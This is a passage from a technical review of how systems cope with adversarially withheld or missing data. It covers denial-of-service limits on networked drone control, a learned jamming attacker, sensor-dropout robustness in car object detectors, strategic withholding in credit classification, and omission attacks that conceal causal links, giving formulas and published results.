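A good estimate is of little use if commands can't reach the motors. De Persis and Tesi (2015), in *Input-to-State Stabilizing Control Under Denial-of-Service*, study a system whose controller is at the other end of a network. During an outage no measurement reaches the controller and no command reaches the motors, which keep applying the last command they received. The attacker may choose any timing within two limits. Over any period of t seconds,

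number of outages ≤ η + t/τ<sub>D</sub>, and

total time without communication ≤ κ + t/T.

In the long run, outages start at most once every τ<sub>D</sub> seconds on average and take up at most 1/T of the time. The constants η and κ allow outages to exceed these limits temporarily. κ and T also limit any one outage to κT/(T − 1) seconds, which is about 2.2 seconds for κ = 2 and T = 10.

Ignoring disturbances, a measure of the system's squared distance from its target shrinks at a rate of at least ω<sub>1</sub> while communication works and grows at a rate of at most ω<sub>2</sub> during an outage. If outages take up a share s of the time, the shrinking outweighs the growth when ω<sub>1</sub>(1 − s) > ω<sub>2</sub>s, or s < ω<sub>1</sub>/(ω<sub>1</sub> + ω<sub>2</sub>).

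There is one extra cost. The controller can't use a restored link until its next attempt to transmit, so each outage may last up to Δ<sub>*</sub> seconds longer in practice, where Δ<sub>*</sub> is the longest wait between attempts during an outage. The full condition is

Δ<sub>*</sub>/τ<sub>D</sub> + 1/T < ω<sub>1</sub>/(ω<sub>1</sub> + ω<sub>2</sub>).

A system that meets this condition returns exponentially fast to a region around its target, and the region's size is proportional to the largest disturbance.

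Under this condition, a simple defence is to retry faster during an outage. Suppose the right-hand side is 0.097 and outages start once a second on average. A controller that retries every 0.1 seconds has no guarantee, because the first term alone is 0.1, which is over the limit. Retrying every 0.01 seconds cuts that term to 0.01 and leaves room for outages totalling nearly 9% of the time. However, the controller then transmits ten times as often while the link is down, which uses power and may crowd out other users.

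The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a design that fails it may still work. It can also be very conservative. De Persis and Tesi try two controllers, one at a time, on an unstable system. The condition guarantees stability for outages of up to about 3% of the time with the first controller and about 10% with the second. In simulation, the second controller kept the system stable through random outages that took up about 42% of the time.

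Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a safe flight either. The condition doesn't include κ, the permitted temporary excess, but the limit on how far the system may stray before it recovers grows exponentially with κ. A drone could meet the condition and still hit a wall, so the engineer has to compare the largest possible excursion with the space available.

Disturbances such as wind make the requirements stricter. In *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service*, De Persis and Tesi (2013) had earlier found a condition on total outage time alone, for a system without disturbances whose controller resumes the moment the link returns. The later paper shows that, without disturbances, a system can settle even if its outages keep getting longer, as long as they take up a small enough share of the time, because an outage does less harm the closer the system is to its target. With disturbances,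 an unstable system can't be kept near its target if there is no limit on how long an outage can last. De Persis and Tesi extended the approach to nonlinear systems in *On resilient control of nonlinear systems under Denial-of-Service* (2014).

The mathematical results cover different things, so passing one test is no substitute for another.

| Result | Assumption about losses | What stays bounded | Main weakness against an adversary |
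|---|---|---|---|
| Sinopoli and colleagues | Independent, at a fixed rate | Expected squared error of the estimate | The adversary can bunch the losses |
| Wu and colleagues | Outages start and end with fixed probabilities | Expected squared error of the estimate | The adversary can prolong an outage at the worst moment |
| De Persis and Tesi | Any timing, within limits on number and total length | The distance of the system itself from its target | The system may stray a long way first, and someone has to justify the limits |

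De Persis and Tesi offer the best basis for planning against a deliberate attack, but the limits they assume on the attack need supporting evidence, such as the jammer's battery power or how long the drone stays within the jammer's range.

### An attacker that learns when to block

In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained a program to decide when to block a controller's commands and for how long. The goal was to do the most damage with the least blocked time. During an outage, the motors hold the last command, as in De Persis and Tesi's model, but the controller still receives its measurements.

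The researchers simulated a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and a four-rotor drone that moves only in a vertical plane. Each system had four controllers to attack. One sent commands at fixed short intervals, and Haroon's group had trained the other three to communicate less often. The researchers compared the learned attacker with two simpler ones. The periodic attacker blocks four time steps at every other decision, whatever the drone is doing. The greedy attacker blocks for as long as it can whenever a one-step prediction shows that the held command will make the system less stable.

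The main measure is jam time per failure, the total seconds of blocking in a run that ends in a crash, averaged over such runs. It leaves out the time when commands get through, so it can be shorter than the time to a crash. In a sample run with the pole on a cart, the periodic attacker took 1.32 seconds to bring the pole down but blocked only 49% of that time, or about 0.65 seconds. The greedy attacker blocked continuously and took 0.64 seconds. The learned attacker waited about 0.24 seconds, then blocked until the pole passed its limit at 0.56 seconds, blocking for about 0.32 seconds in total.

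For the simulated drone, the results depend heavily on the controller.

| Drone controller, by average time between commands | Periodic attacker | Greedy attacker | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0.04 s | 1.99 s | 2.07 s | 0.76 s |
| Trained, 0.11 s | 0.60 s | 1.56 s | 1.07 s |
| Trained, 0.21 s | 0.64 s | 1.85 s | 1.24 s |
| Trained, 0.26 s | 0.92 s | 1.83 s | 0.65 s |

The learned attacker crashed the drone in every run with all four controllers. The greedy attacker crashed the fixed controller in only 58% of runs, and its average covers only those runs. But periodic blocking needed less time than the learned attacker against two of the trained controllers. Haroon and colleagues think the blocking happened to match the timing of those controllers' commands. The learned attacker's results against these two also varied widely between training runs, so more training might change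 the ranking.

They then gave the attacker a worse view of the drone, testing only the controller that sends a command every 0.26 seconds on average. They added noise to the attacker's observations or hid the drone's speeds, and retrained the attacker under each condition. It still crashed the drone every time, with 0.47–0.68 seconds of blocking, compared with 0.92 for the periodic attacker and 1.75–1.86 for the greedy one. The heaviest noise was larger than the typical starting value of any quantity the attacker observed. These results suggest that a noisy or partial view of the drone may be enough to crash it. Because the drone's own sensors worked normally throughout, the results don't show how a drone with degraded sensors would cope.

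The attack on the fixed drone controller also shows that shorter outages can do more damage than one long one. Blocking every command for the first 3.2 seconds crashed the drone in 91% of runs. The learned attacker crashed it in every run while blocking commands for an average of only 0.76 seconds, usually in one or two bursts. A likely reason is that letting a command through gives the attacker some control over which command the motors hold. A command to tilt, meant to last a fraction of a second, can tip the drone over if it lasts much longer.

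Haroon and colleagues also derive a minimum number of blocked time steps, N, below which an attack that starts at once can't cause a crash:

N ≥ ln(V<sub>crit</sub>/V<sub>0</sub>) / (2 ln G).

V<sub>0</sub> is a squared measure of the drone's initial distance from a steady hover, V<sub>crit</sub> is its value at the edge of safety, and G is the most the unsquared distance can grow in one blocked step. For the simulated drone, the formula gives five steps, or 0.2 seconds. An engineer can calculate this number before testing, but the proof uses a simplified linear model and assumes the motors are holding the command for a steady hover.

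No real aircraft flew in these experiments. The attacker could block every command within a chosen 0.04-second step, whereas a real jammer must detect the drone's state, react and overpower the link in time. The controllers did not adapt to the attack, while the attacker trained against each one for up to 25,000 runs. A delivery drone normally balances itself with an onboard computer wired to its motors, so jamming the operator's radio would not block these commands. The study is more relevant to machines that a distant computer balances over a wireless link, or to attackers who already have access to the drone's internal wiring.

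### Defences and what they cost

**Inertial dead reckoning** updates the last known position using measured acceleration and rotation. No satellite jammer can interrupt it, but its errors accumulate quickly. A constant acceleration error of b metres per second squared produces a position error of about ½bt² metres after t seconds. With b = 0.05, the position error is 2.5 metres after ten seconds and 90 metres after a minute. An error of 0.3 degrees in the drone's estimated tilt is enough to cause an acceleration error of this size, because part of gravity then registers as sideways acceleration. Over a twenty-minute outage like the one in the Netherlands, the drift would reach tens of kilometres. Better inertial units drift far less, but the best are too heavy and expensive for a small delivery drone.

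**Visual navigation** can work in two ways. The drone can compare successive camera images to measure its own movement, which slows the drift but doesn't stop it. Or it can match camera images to a stored map, which gives a fresh position and removes the accumulated error. Both methods need computing power and a view with enough detail, so they can fail in fog or darkness, or over open water or fresh snow. A map made in summer may also match poorly in winter. The operator has to keep the map up to date and protect it from tampering.

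**Terrain navigation** needs less light. The drone measures its height above the ground along its route and looks for the same rise and fall in a stored elevation map. This works well over hills but badly over flat country, where many routes have the same profile. Over a town, the map has to include buildings. The drone also needs a separate measure of altitude, usually from the barometer, which adds another dependency to the channel table.

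A long outage also makes the filter more likely to accept a wrong position when measurements return. A common safeguard rejects measurements that are too far from the prediction, for example by more than three times the typical error. In the earlier example, that limit widens from 3 units to about 46 after ten missed measurements. The filter has to accept larger corrections or it would never recover, but this can also let through a wrong map match or a counterfeit satellite signal. Requiring two independent sources to agree before accepting a large correction helps, but prolongs the outage.

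**Buffered commands** protect a machine whose controller is elsewhere. The controller sends several commands in each message, for example its next twenty, and the machine works through them if nothing newer arrives, so it doesn't have to hold a single stale command. This requires longer messages, and a clock and some memory on the machine. The later commands are also based on predictions, so they can't respond to a gust that arrives during the outage. If the machine is unstable, the prediction errors grow as they do in the Kalman filter. The last command in the buffer should leave the machine in a state it can hold safely, such as a hover.

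Moving the controller onto the machine removes the command link but adds weight and power use. *Networked Systems under Denial-of-Service* (2017) compares remote and co-located controllers under similar limits on outages to De Persis and Tesi's. A drone that balances itself and takes only its destination by radio can wait much longer for the next message than one that needs a command for every movement.

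**Extra measurements before an expected outage** give the filter a better starting point, but the benefit is limited when errors grow quickly. In the earlier example with noisier measurements (R = 2.5), the variance is about 429 after ten missed measurements. If the filter averages ten independent measurements at the last step before the outage, instead of using one, the variance after ten misses is about 271. One more miss brings it back to about 424, so the nine extra measurements let the filter go roughly one more step before it reaches about the same variance.

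Taking extra readings just before the jamming starts helps more with a drone's position, because a small error in speed causes most of the position error over a short outage. An error of 0.2 metres a second adds 12 metres in a minute, so halving it removes six. However, the operator has to know roughly where the jamming starts, and the extra readings use power and radio time. Ten satellite fixes taken within a second also share most of their errors, so they improve the estimate far less than ten independent ones would. A few readings from a different kind of sensor, such as a camera matched to a map, would usually help more.

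## Building models that still work when inputs are missing

A Kalman filter has an equation for handling a missing measurement, but a trained model usually has no equivalent. If a neural network has learned to spot obstacles at a landing site from camera and lidar data together, its behaviour without the lidar depends on how much it happened to learn from the camera alone. Engineers can prepare the model for missing inputs during training or add software that handles them when they occur.

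### Training against the worst deletion

*Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) shows how to train a simple classifier against an adversary who can delete up to K inputs from each case. The classifier multiplies each input x<sub>j</sub> by a weight w<sub>j</sub>, adds up the results and a fixed offset, and classifies the case by the sign of the total. A deleted input contributes zero to the total.

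Suppose a positive score means there is an obstacle on the landing spot. Two models score the same real obstacle, and both have an offset of −0.5.

| Model | Contributions of the four inputs | Score with all inputs | Score without the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

Model A is slightly more confident, but deleting one input makes it fail to detect the obstacle. Model B would still detect the obstacle, with a score of 0.2, after losing its three largest contributions.

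A common training penalty for errors, the hinge loss, is max(0, 1 − y × score), where y is +1 or −1 depending on the correct answer. Both models score above 1 with all their inputs, so both have a loss of zero. Globerson and Roweis replace it with

max(0, 1 − y × score + s),

where s is the sum of the K largest contributions to the correct answer, the ones an adversary would delete. With K = 1, model A's loss is now 1.1 and model B's is still zero. Training then minimises

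½‖w‖² + C × (the sum of these losses over all examples),

where C sets how much errors matter compared with large weights. The first term already spreads weight a little in ordinary training, whatever the threat. The added s makes it costly to depend on any K inputs in particular, so training moves weight from the dominant input to others that support the same answer.

That only works if the other inputs carry relevant information. If three of the four inputs contain no information about obstacles, no training method can produce model B. The guarantee also holds only up to K, which an engineer should take from the adversary's budget in the channel table.

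In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, Globerson and Roweis trained on 50 examples of each digit and deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels in each test image. Their method lost less accuracy than a standard classifier. But they deleted the pixels at random, so the test didn't measure protection against an adversary who chooses what to delete, which the method is meant to provide. On a public set of spam emails, the method did better than the standard classifier even with nothing deleted, perhaps because the standard classifier had relied too heavily on a few words in its small training set.

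They also consider an adversary who must delete the same inputs from every case, much as a jammer cuts one sensor for a whole flight. This adversary is weaker, but training against it can be harder because there is no quick way to find the worst set of inputs. Choosing 10 of the 57 word counts in the spam data gives about 43 billion sets to check, while a system that loses one of its three sensors has only three.

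### What each defence assumes

Worst-case training is one of four main approaches.

| Approach | What it assumes about missing data | How a chosen deletion can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case training | No more than K inputs are missing in any one case | Delete more than K, or inputs that nothing else can replace |
| Hiding inputs at random during training | Gaps in use resemble those in training | Delete a harmful combination that training rarely produced |
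| Filling in missing values | Other or earlier values predict the missing ones | Delete values that differ from what the software would fill in |
| A separate model for each pattern of loss | The pattern of gaps reveals little about the missing values, and each model has enough training data | Create the pattern whose model gives the answer the adversary wants |

Random hiding, often called dropout, is simple and works with any neural network. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, a 2014 paper, found that training on random blanks made digit classifiers more robust to random pixel deletion. *Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation* (2015) reports that dropout made fewer errors than Globerson and Roweis's method on this kind of test, especially with more than half the pixels missing. This is expected, because the test deletes pixels in the same way as the training, so it is not evidence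 that random hiding would do better against an adversary who picks the pixels.

The example above shows why random hiding might do worse than worst-case training. If training hides one of model A's four inputs at random, only one choice in four causes an error, and the average loss is 0.275. Worst-case training uses the full loss of 1.1 from that choice. With hundreds of inputs, random hiding may almost never hide the most harmful combination.

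With only a few sensors, the difference largely disappears, because training can cover every combination of working and missing sensors. Three sensors, for example, have only seven combinations in which at least one works. An adversary can still choose when to cut a sensor, but can't create a combination the model has never seen.

### Cameras, lidar and radar with a sensor removed

Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on cars. Many use nuScenes, a set of 1,000 short driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras and a lidar. The usual score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct.

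*SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) compares its detector with two earlier ones, BEVFusion and UniBEV. *ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) gives figures for a fourth detector, CMT.

| Detector | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 56.4 | 1.1 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 60.0 | 0.3 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.0 |

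BEVFusion and CMT are among the best models here when the cameras and lidar both work, but they are almost useless without lidar. BEVFusion's design assumes that both sensors are present. Li and colleagues say that CMT was trained with camera inputs hidden at random, which probably helps explain why it copes with losing the cameras but not the lidar.

SB-BEVFusion averages lidar and camera features when both are present and passes on whichever remains when one is missing. Essl and colleagues trained it on three versions of every example, with both sensors, with lidar only and with cameras only. The model kept more accuracy than UniBEV when cameras were missing but less when lidar was missing, so the better choice depends on which sensor an adversary is more likely to cut off.

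*MambaFusion* (2026) describes a detector trained with a 15% chance of hiding a sensor. It keeps 85% of its score without cameras and 67% without lidar. BEVFusion keeps about 84% without cameras, so MambaFusion's result without lidar is more impressive. *LiteFusion* (2025) instead builds the detector around the cameras, treats lidar as an optional addition, and reports a score of 39.2 without lidar. Scores from separate papers are only roughly comparable because the detectors differ in the networks that process camera images and in other design choices.

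*Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (Paek and Kong, 2025) added radar and trained one model on all seven combinations of the three sensors. The test data, K-Radar, includes sleet and heavy snow. The scores below are average precision for detecting cars, where a detection counts as correct if the predicted and true boxes share at least 30% of their combined volume.

| Working sensors | All conditions | Sleet | Heavy snow |
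|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, lidar and radar | 79.3 | 74.2 | 65.8 |
| Lidar and radar | 77.3 | 74.4 | 65.4 |
| Camera and lidar | 76.4 | 64.2 | 57.1 |
| Camera and radar | 52.7 | 46.0 | 57.2 |
| Lidar only | 73.0 | 64.9 | 54.5 |
| Radar only | 47.3 | 45.9 | 56.5 |
| Camera only | 14.8 | – | – |

If one sensor fails at random, the average score across all conditions is 68.8. An adversary who can cut any one sensor will choose the lidar, which leaves a score of 52.7, so that is the figure to plan for. Removing the radar lowers the score by about three points overall but by ten in sleet, so an adversary may gain more by waiting for bad weather than by mounting a stronger attack.

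Training on all seven sensor combinations improved the model's score when every sensor worked, from 77.5 to 79.3. The model also scored higher with a damaged lidar than with no lidar, 58.9 versus 52.7. But the damage wasn't designed to mislead the model, and a counterfeit signal could be worse than no signal.

These tests remove a sensor's data completely. SB-BEVFusion can pass on the remaining data only if the software detects that a sensor is missing. The software might not detect a suspended inertial chip that keeps returning constant values, as one did in Erba's tests.

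### Choosing between models for each loss

A designer can also keep separate models for different combinations of available inputs. The number needed to cover every combination roughly doubles with each extra input, so three inputs require seven models and 20 require more than a million. Most designs therefore cover only a few combinations.

*Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) uses three decoders, the parts of the network that turn sensor features into detections. One uses the cameras, one the lidar and one both. A router chooses which decoder to use for each possible object. The system scored 4.2 points more than CMT when the lidar dropped out and 1.9 more when the cameras did.

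In *SARFusion*, Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026) use a router to choose between camera and lidar for each object, and they guide it with an estimate of the overall driving conditions. Choosing object by object makes sense because a distant pedestrian may be clear in the image but return few lidar points, while a nearby car may be easier to locate by lidar. They trained the router by degrading or removing sensor data and rewarding it for choosing the more reliable source. Their detector, which they also tested in fog, snow, rain and strong sunlight, scored 72.5 on the nuScenes test set.

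An adversary can also attack the router. It estimates reliability from the same sensor data that may be damaged, and it is trained on the kinds of damage its developers thought to simulate. An attack that leaves the lidar data looking healthy could make it choose the wrong decoder.

### Filling in what is missing

ModalPatch, a system by Li and colleagues, stores each sensor's features from the last six frames and uses them to predict the current features when that sensor drops out. It then estimates how uncertain each prediction is and gives the less certain parts less weight when combining the sensors. The original detector needs no retraining.

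Li and colleagues dropped camera and lidar frames independently, so at a 50% rate both sensors were missing about a quarter of the time.

| Detector | No loss | 10% dropped | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 70.1 | 60.5 | 42.9 | 27.2 |
| CMT with ModalPatch | 70.1 | 68.0 | 58.8 | 44.2 |
| BEVFusion | 68.7 | 60.7 | 43.3 | 27.7 |
| BEVFusion with ModalPatch | 68.7 | 63.4 | 50.6 | 31.4 |

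ModalPatch helps CMT a lot and BEVFusion modestly. It can't do much for a detector that performs poorly with the remaining sensor. For example, with only cameras, and half of their frames missing, it raised CMT's score from 0.02 to 0.17. It also slowed the four detectors tested from an average of 5.3 frames a second to 4.9.

Testing with independent losses favours ModalPatch, as it did the Kalman filter, because such losses rarely produce long outages. ModalPatch stores its own predictions during an outage, so after six missed frames its memory for that sensor contains only predictions, and each new one builds on earlier errors. A car that first comes into view during a complete outage isn't in the memory.

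Simpler systems fill a gap with an average or an estimate from other inputs. If an adversary removes unusual values, these systems replace them with ordinary ones. For example, if an adversary blocks a drone's wind reading during a gust, filling in the usual wind speed would hide the gust.

### False values hidden in ordinary gaps

Gaps in the data also help an adversary hide false data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* compares two detectors of bad road-vehicle messages. One is a neural network that reads messages in sequence, keeps track of its previous decisions and learns from rewards for correct answers. The other, XGBoost, combines many decision trees and treats each window of messages separately. The main score is F1, which is 1 when a detector catches every bad message without false alarms.

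With ordinary gaps, the sequential detector usually did better than XGBoost. When 20% of values were missing completely at random, both struggled to detect vehicles that kept broadcasting the same false position. The sequential detector's F1 fell from 0.98 to 0.58, and XGBoost's fell from 0.88 to 0.59. When the chance of a gap depended on the missing value itself, they scored 0.91 and 0.81. These gaps left more of the sequence intact, although statisticians generally find them harder to handle. The formula that produced them wasn't designed to mislead the detectors, so these results don't show how either would handle gaps chosen by an adversary.

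The ranking reversed when an adversary put false values into the gaps. In tests on vehicles sending random speeds, the attack succeeded against the sequential detector 58–78% of the time and against XGBoost 0.3–35% of the time. With gaps in just 1% of the data, the attack succeeded against the sequential detector more than 70% of the time. The detector's overall accuracy stayed between 88% and 93%, so an operator watching only that figure could miss the problem.

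It reversed again when the adversary suppressed values in complete data.

| Attack on complete data | Sequential detector's F1 | XGBoost's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Weakest of five intensities | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Second weakest | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Strongest | 0.93 | 0.83 |

The sequential detector gradually missed more bad messages, while XGBoost suddenly began raising many false alarms. The researchers think XGBoost had lost a few features it relied on heavily, like model A in the earlier example.

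The adversary refilled the suppressed entries with values well below average, so this test can't distinguish the harm of losing true values from the harm of adding false ones. The researchers hadn't trained either detector against these attacks, and doing so might change the ranking. For now, the sequential detector's better score under ordinary gaps is a poor guide to which detector is safer against an adversary.

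### When the person being judged withholds data

Sometimes the person a model is judging controls which inputs it receives. US college applicants may take both standard admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT, and report only the better result. The college can't tell them from applicants who took one test. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) assumes that applicants know the decision rule and can hide, but not change, any of their own data.

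Suppose past results suggest that a college should accept applicants with a high SAT score and those who took only the ACT and scored high, but reject those with a low SAT score and a high ACT score. Applicants in the last group can hide their SAT score and look like the ACT-only group, so the college has to accept both groups or reject both. In Krishnaswamy and colleagues' example, rejecting both causes fewer errors, so applicants who really took only the ACT are rejected too.

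A rule is "truthful" if hiding data never helps:

f(x) ≥ f(x′) whenever x′ is x with some values left blank,

where f is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Krishnaswamy and colleagues give two practical ways to build one, besides a method that finds the best possible rule when the college knows the full distribution of applicants.

The hill-climbing method trains several classifiers, each of which uses a particular set of inputs and rejects any applicant who leaves one of them blank. An applicant succeeds if any classifier accepts them, so supplying more data only gives them more chances. During training, each classifier concentrates on examples that the others reject.

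The other method is a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to estimate the chance of a good outcome. It allows no negative inputs or weights and counts a blank as zero, so leaving an input blank can never raise the score. To include something that counts against an applicant, such as debt, the lender can use a fixed ceiling minus the debt as the input. A blank then counts as debt at the ceiling.

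Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested these methods on credit data from four countries, removing 20% of values at random to imitate natural gaps. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. The table shows accuracy with four inputs when applicants report everything they have and when they hide whatever it helps them to hide.

| Method | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
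|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 80.8% → 54.5% | 63.1% → 50.8% | 67.0% → 51.1% | 66.5% → 59.0% |
| Filling in typical values | 79.6% → 79.1% | 66.3% → 58.0% | 71.4% → 66.0% | 67.0% → 61.8% |
| Hill-climbing | 79.2%, unchanged | 63.9%, unchanged | 65.9%, unchanged | 64.8%, unchanged |

The separate models failed badly because applicants could pick whichever one accepted them. Filling in typical values stayed accurate on the Australian data, where the typical value usually counted against the applicant, and did as well as hill-climbing on the Polish data. It did much worse when applicants had more inputs to choose from. With all available inputs, its accuracy under strategic hiding fell to 50.7% on the Polish data and 50.1% on the Taiwanese data, compared with 77.3% and 66.7% for the restricted logistic regression with numerical inputs sorted into bands.

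No real applicants took part. The researchers assumed that everyone knew the rule and responded perfectly, and that the lender had honest records for training. Applicants who misjudge the rule may hide the wrong thing, so real losses could be smaller, at least until they learn.

### Treating a blank as bad news

If everyone has the requested data, the lender can reject any application with a blank. Nobody then gains by hiding data, and honest applicants lose nothing. The policy also works for a machine whose maker can guarantee that a value is always available, such as a drone that must report its battery charge before take-off.

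Some people leave fields blank because they don't have the data. An immigrant with no local credit history may be a reliable borrower, but looks the same on paper as someone hiding a default. Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may hurt people with more missing data, and that this is partly unavoidable because if one applicant could succeed with every field blank, anyone could. The harm is particularly unfair when gaps are more common in some groups than others. The credit tests removed values at random, which doesn't reproduce this pattern, so the accuracy figures give little indication of who would be harmed.

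A lender can reduce the harm by accepting other evidence, such as rent payments, or by asking a third party whether a credit record exists. If the third party confirms that an applicant has no credit history, the lender can distinguish them from someone who is hiding one.

Treating missing data as a bad sign also assumes that the person being judged controls what is missing. If a rival can delete an applicant's records, this rule lets the rival get the applicant rejected. A drone that treats a missing lidar reflection as an obstacle has a similar problem. It is less likely to fly into a wall, but anyone who can blind the lidar may be able to stop the drone from landing.

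## What withheld training data does to a model

An operator that retrains its software on flight logs may be missing some of them, either by chance or because someone chose which ones to remove. Similar losses occur when devices stop contributing to federated learning, in which many devices train one shared model, or when owners make their images and text useless for training. Stored logs are the simplest case to analyse.

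### Random loss and chosen loss

Suppose the operator has 1,000 delivery logs, of which 100 record a failure. If a fault destroys 50 logs at random, about five of them will record failures, and the expected failure rate among the rest is still 10%. The loss only makes the estimate slightly less precise. If these flights are a sample of all the flights the drones might make, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) rises from 0.95 to 0.97 percentage points.

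If an adversary removes 50 failures instead, the remaining logs contain 50 failures in 950 flights, or 5.3%. The standard error calculated from those logs is only 0.72 points, so the estimate looks more precise than the correct one even though it is badly wrong.

An analyst who knows only that 50 of the 1,000 logs are missing can still work out a range that must contain the true rate. If all 50 missing flights succeeded, there were 50 failures in 1,000 flights, or 5%. If they all failed, there were 100, or 10%. In general, if a share m of the records is missing and a share p of the remaining ones are failures, then

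(1 − m)p ≤ failure rate ≤ (1 − m)p + m.

This range is m wide, whatever the sample size. With a million logs and 50,000 missing, the sampling error almost disappears, but the range is still 5% to 10%. To narrow it, the analyst has to recover some of the missing records or assume something about why they are missing.

These worst-case bounds may be enough for a decision. An operator that must keep its failure rate below 12% has met the requirement, but if the limit is 8%, it can't tell from the logs whether it has. For an average, such as mean wind speed, the analyst also needs to know the smallest and largest possible values. If the wind could have been anything from 0 to 30 metres a second, losing 5% of the readings means the average can only be narrowed to a range 1.5 metres a second wide.

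The bounds can be almost useless for rare conditions. Suppose only 60 of the 1,000 flights took place in strong wind, and the adversary deletes 50 of those, leaving ten that all succeeded. If the operator doesn't know the conditions on the missing flights, the failure rate in strong wind could be anywhere from zero to 83% (50 in 60), even though only 5% of the logs are missing. A model trained on the remaining logs would have almost no data on strong wind.

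### Hiding values to conceal a cause

Analysts rarely report such wide ranges. Koyuncu and colleagues cite a handbook's claim that 99% of people who fill in missing data assume, directly or indirectly, that it is missing at random. The attack in their paper *Deception by Omission* depends on this assumption.

In this setting, each sensor digitally signs its readings so the analyst can check that they are genuine. The adversary passes the readings from the sensors to the analyst and can't alter or invent any, but can leave some out. The signatures don't prove that the analyst has received every reading.

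The analyst wants to learn a causal model, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects and an equation for each effect. The adversary wants to remove one arrow, such as the one from strong wind to late delivery. The analyst may have an auditor who would reject a model that fits the auditor's own independent data badly, so the adversary picks a false model that lacks the arrow but is otherwise as close as possible to the true one.

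The adversary then compares how often each combination of values occurs in the true data and in the false model, and hides some records of the combinations that are more common in the true data. The table shows how this would work for 1,000 flights.

| Combination | True data | False model | Share left visible | Flights left visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong wind, late | 300 | 250 | Two-thirds | 200 |
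| Strong wind, on time | 200 | 250 | All | 200 |
| Light wind, late | 200 | 250 | All | 200 |
| Light wind, on time | 300 | 250 | Two-thirds | 200 |

In the true data on 1,000 flights, 60% of deliveries in strong wind are late, compared with 40% in light wind. The adversary hides wind, lateness or both in 200 of the records and leaves the other fields alone. In the remaining 800 records, 50% of deliveries are late in either kind of wind, so wind appears to make no difference.

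This method is called rejection sampling. The adversary leaves a combination x visible with probability

Λ(x)/Λ<sub>max</sub>, where Λ(x) = p<sub>false</sub>(x)/p<sub>true</sub>(x).

Here p<sub>false</sub> and p<sub>true</sub> are the probabilities of x under the two models, and Λ<sub>max</sub> is the largest value of the ratio. In the example, the ratio is 0.83 for the common combinations and 1.25 for the others. The share of flights left visible is 1/Λ<sub>max</sub>, or 80%. The adversary must hide more data to conceal a stronger link. If 90% of deliveries were late in strong wind and 10% in light wind, the adversary would have to hide 80% of the flights.

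Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help. *Deception by Omission* proves that if an analyst assumes the hidden values are missing at random, the false model fits the visible values as well as any model can, as long as it preserves how the other variables depend on the hidden ones. The worst-case bounds are still valid. With 200 flights unaccounted for, they put the share of late deliveries in strong wind between 33% and 67%, and the true share is 60%.

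The researchers also developed a version that trains a neural network to choose which values to hide. This version simulates the analyst's fitting procedure and can include a penalty for hiding too much. They tested the attacks on three data sets and eight versions of the analyst's method, trying to remove one arrow each time, and compared the results with hiding the same amount of data at random.

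| Data | Values hidden overall | Success with chosen values | Success with random values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated: 3 variables, 1,000 records | 27% | 100% against all eight methods | 0% against all eight |
| Simulated: 6 variables, 50,000 records | About 23% | 100% against five methods, 0–60% against three | 0–100% against the same five, 0% against the three |
| Signalling molecules in cells: 11 variables, 853 records | 14% | 70–100% | 15–100% |

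The first test gives the clearest evidence that it matters which values are hidden. In the second, the arrow was weak and 70% of the records lost both of the values it connected, so random loss was sometimes enough to remove it. In the third, one method lost the arrow every time, whether the adversary chose the values or they were hidden at random, so its results can't show whether the choice mattered. With each of the other seven methods, choosing the values worked more often than hiding them at random.

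The overall percentages make the attacks look harder to notice than they were. In the cell data, the adversary hid 51% of the values in three columns. An analyst who found half of a column missing would have good reason to ask why before fitting a model.

### Smaller gaps in ordinary regression

Later experiments by Koyuncu and colleagues needed less missing data. They attacked regression models, which predict an outcome from a weighted sum of inputs, and tried to make one important input look irrelevant. In data on California house prices, for example, they hid some of the median income values.

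They tested three common ways of handling gaps: dropping incomplete records, filling in the average, and estimating the missing value from the other inputs. When the adversary knew which one the analyst used, the attack succeeded on every data set they tried. In most cases the adversary hid between 4.5% and 18.1% of the chosen input's values. The exception was the house-price data, where the adversary hid 40.2% of the incomes when the analyst dropped incomplete records. Hiding the same number of values at random never worked.

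Adversaries did less well when they guessed the analyst's method for handling missing data wrong. Attacks designed for analysts who fill gaps with averages often failed against the other methods, but attacks designed for analysts who drop incomplete records usually still worked. MICE, a more elaborate method that estimates several incomplete variables in turn, resisted the attacks best but still failed on data about diabetes and German credit applicants.

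Checking a model's accuracy may not reveal the attack. In a small demonstration with two inputs, the adversary hid one input in 8.4% of the records. The analyst would have concluded that this input had no detectable effect, yet the model's accuracy fell only from 83.6% to 83.1% because it could rely mainly on the other input. A lender would still be misled if it used the model to decide which information to collect from applicants.

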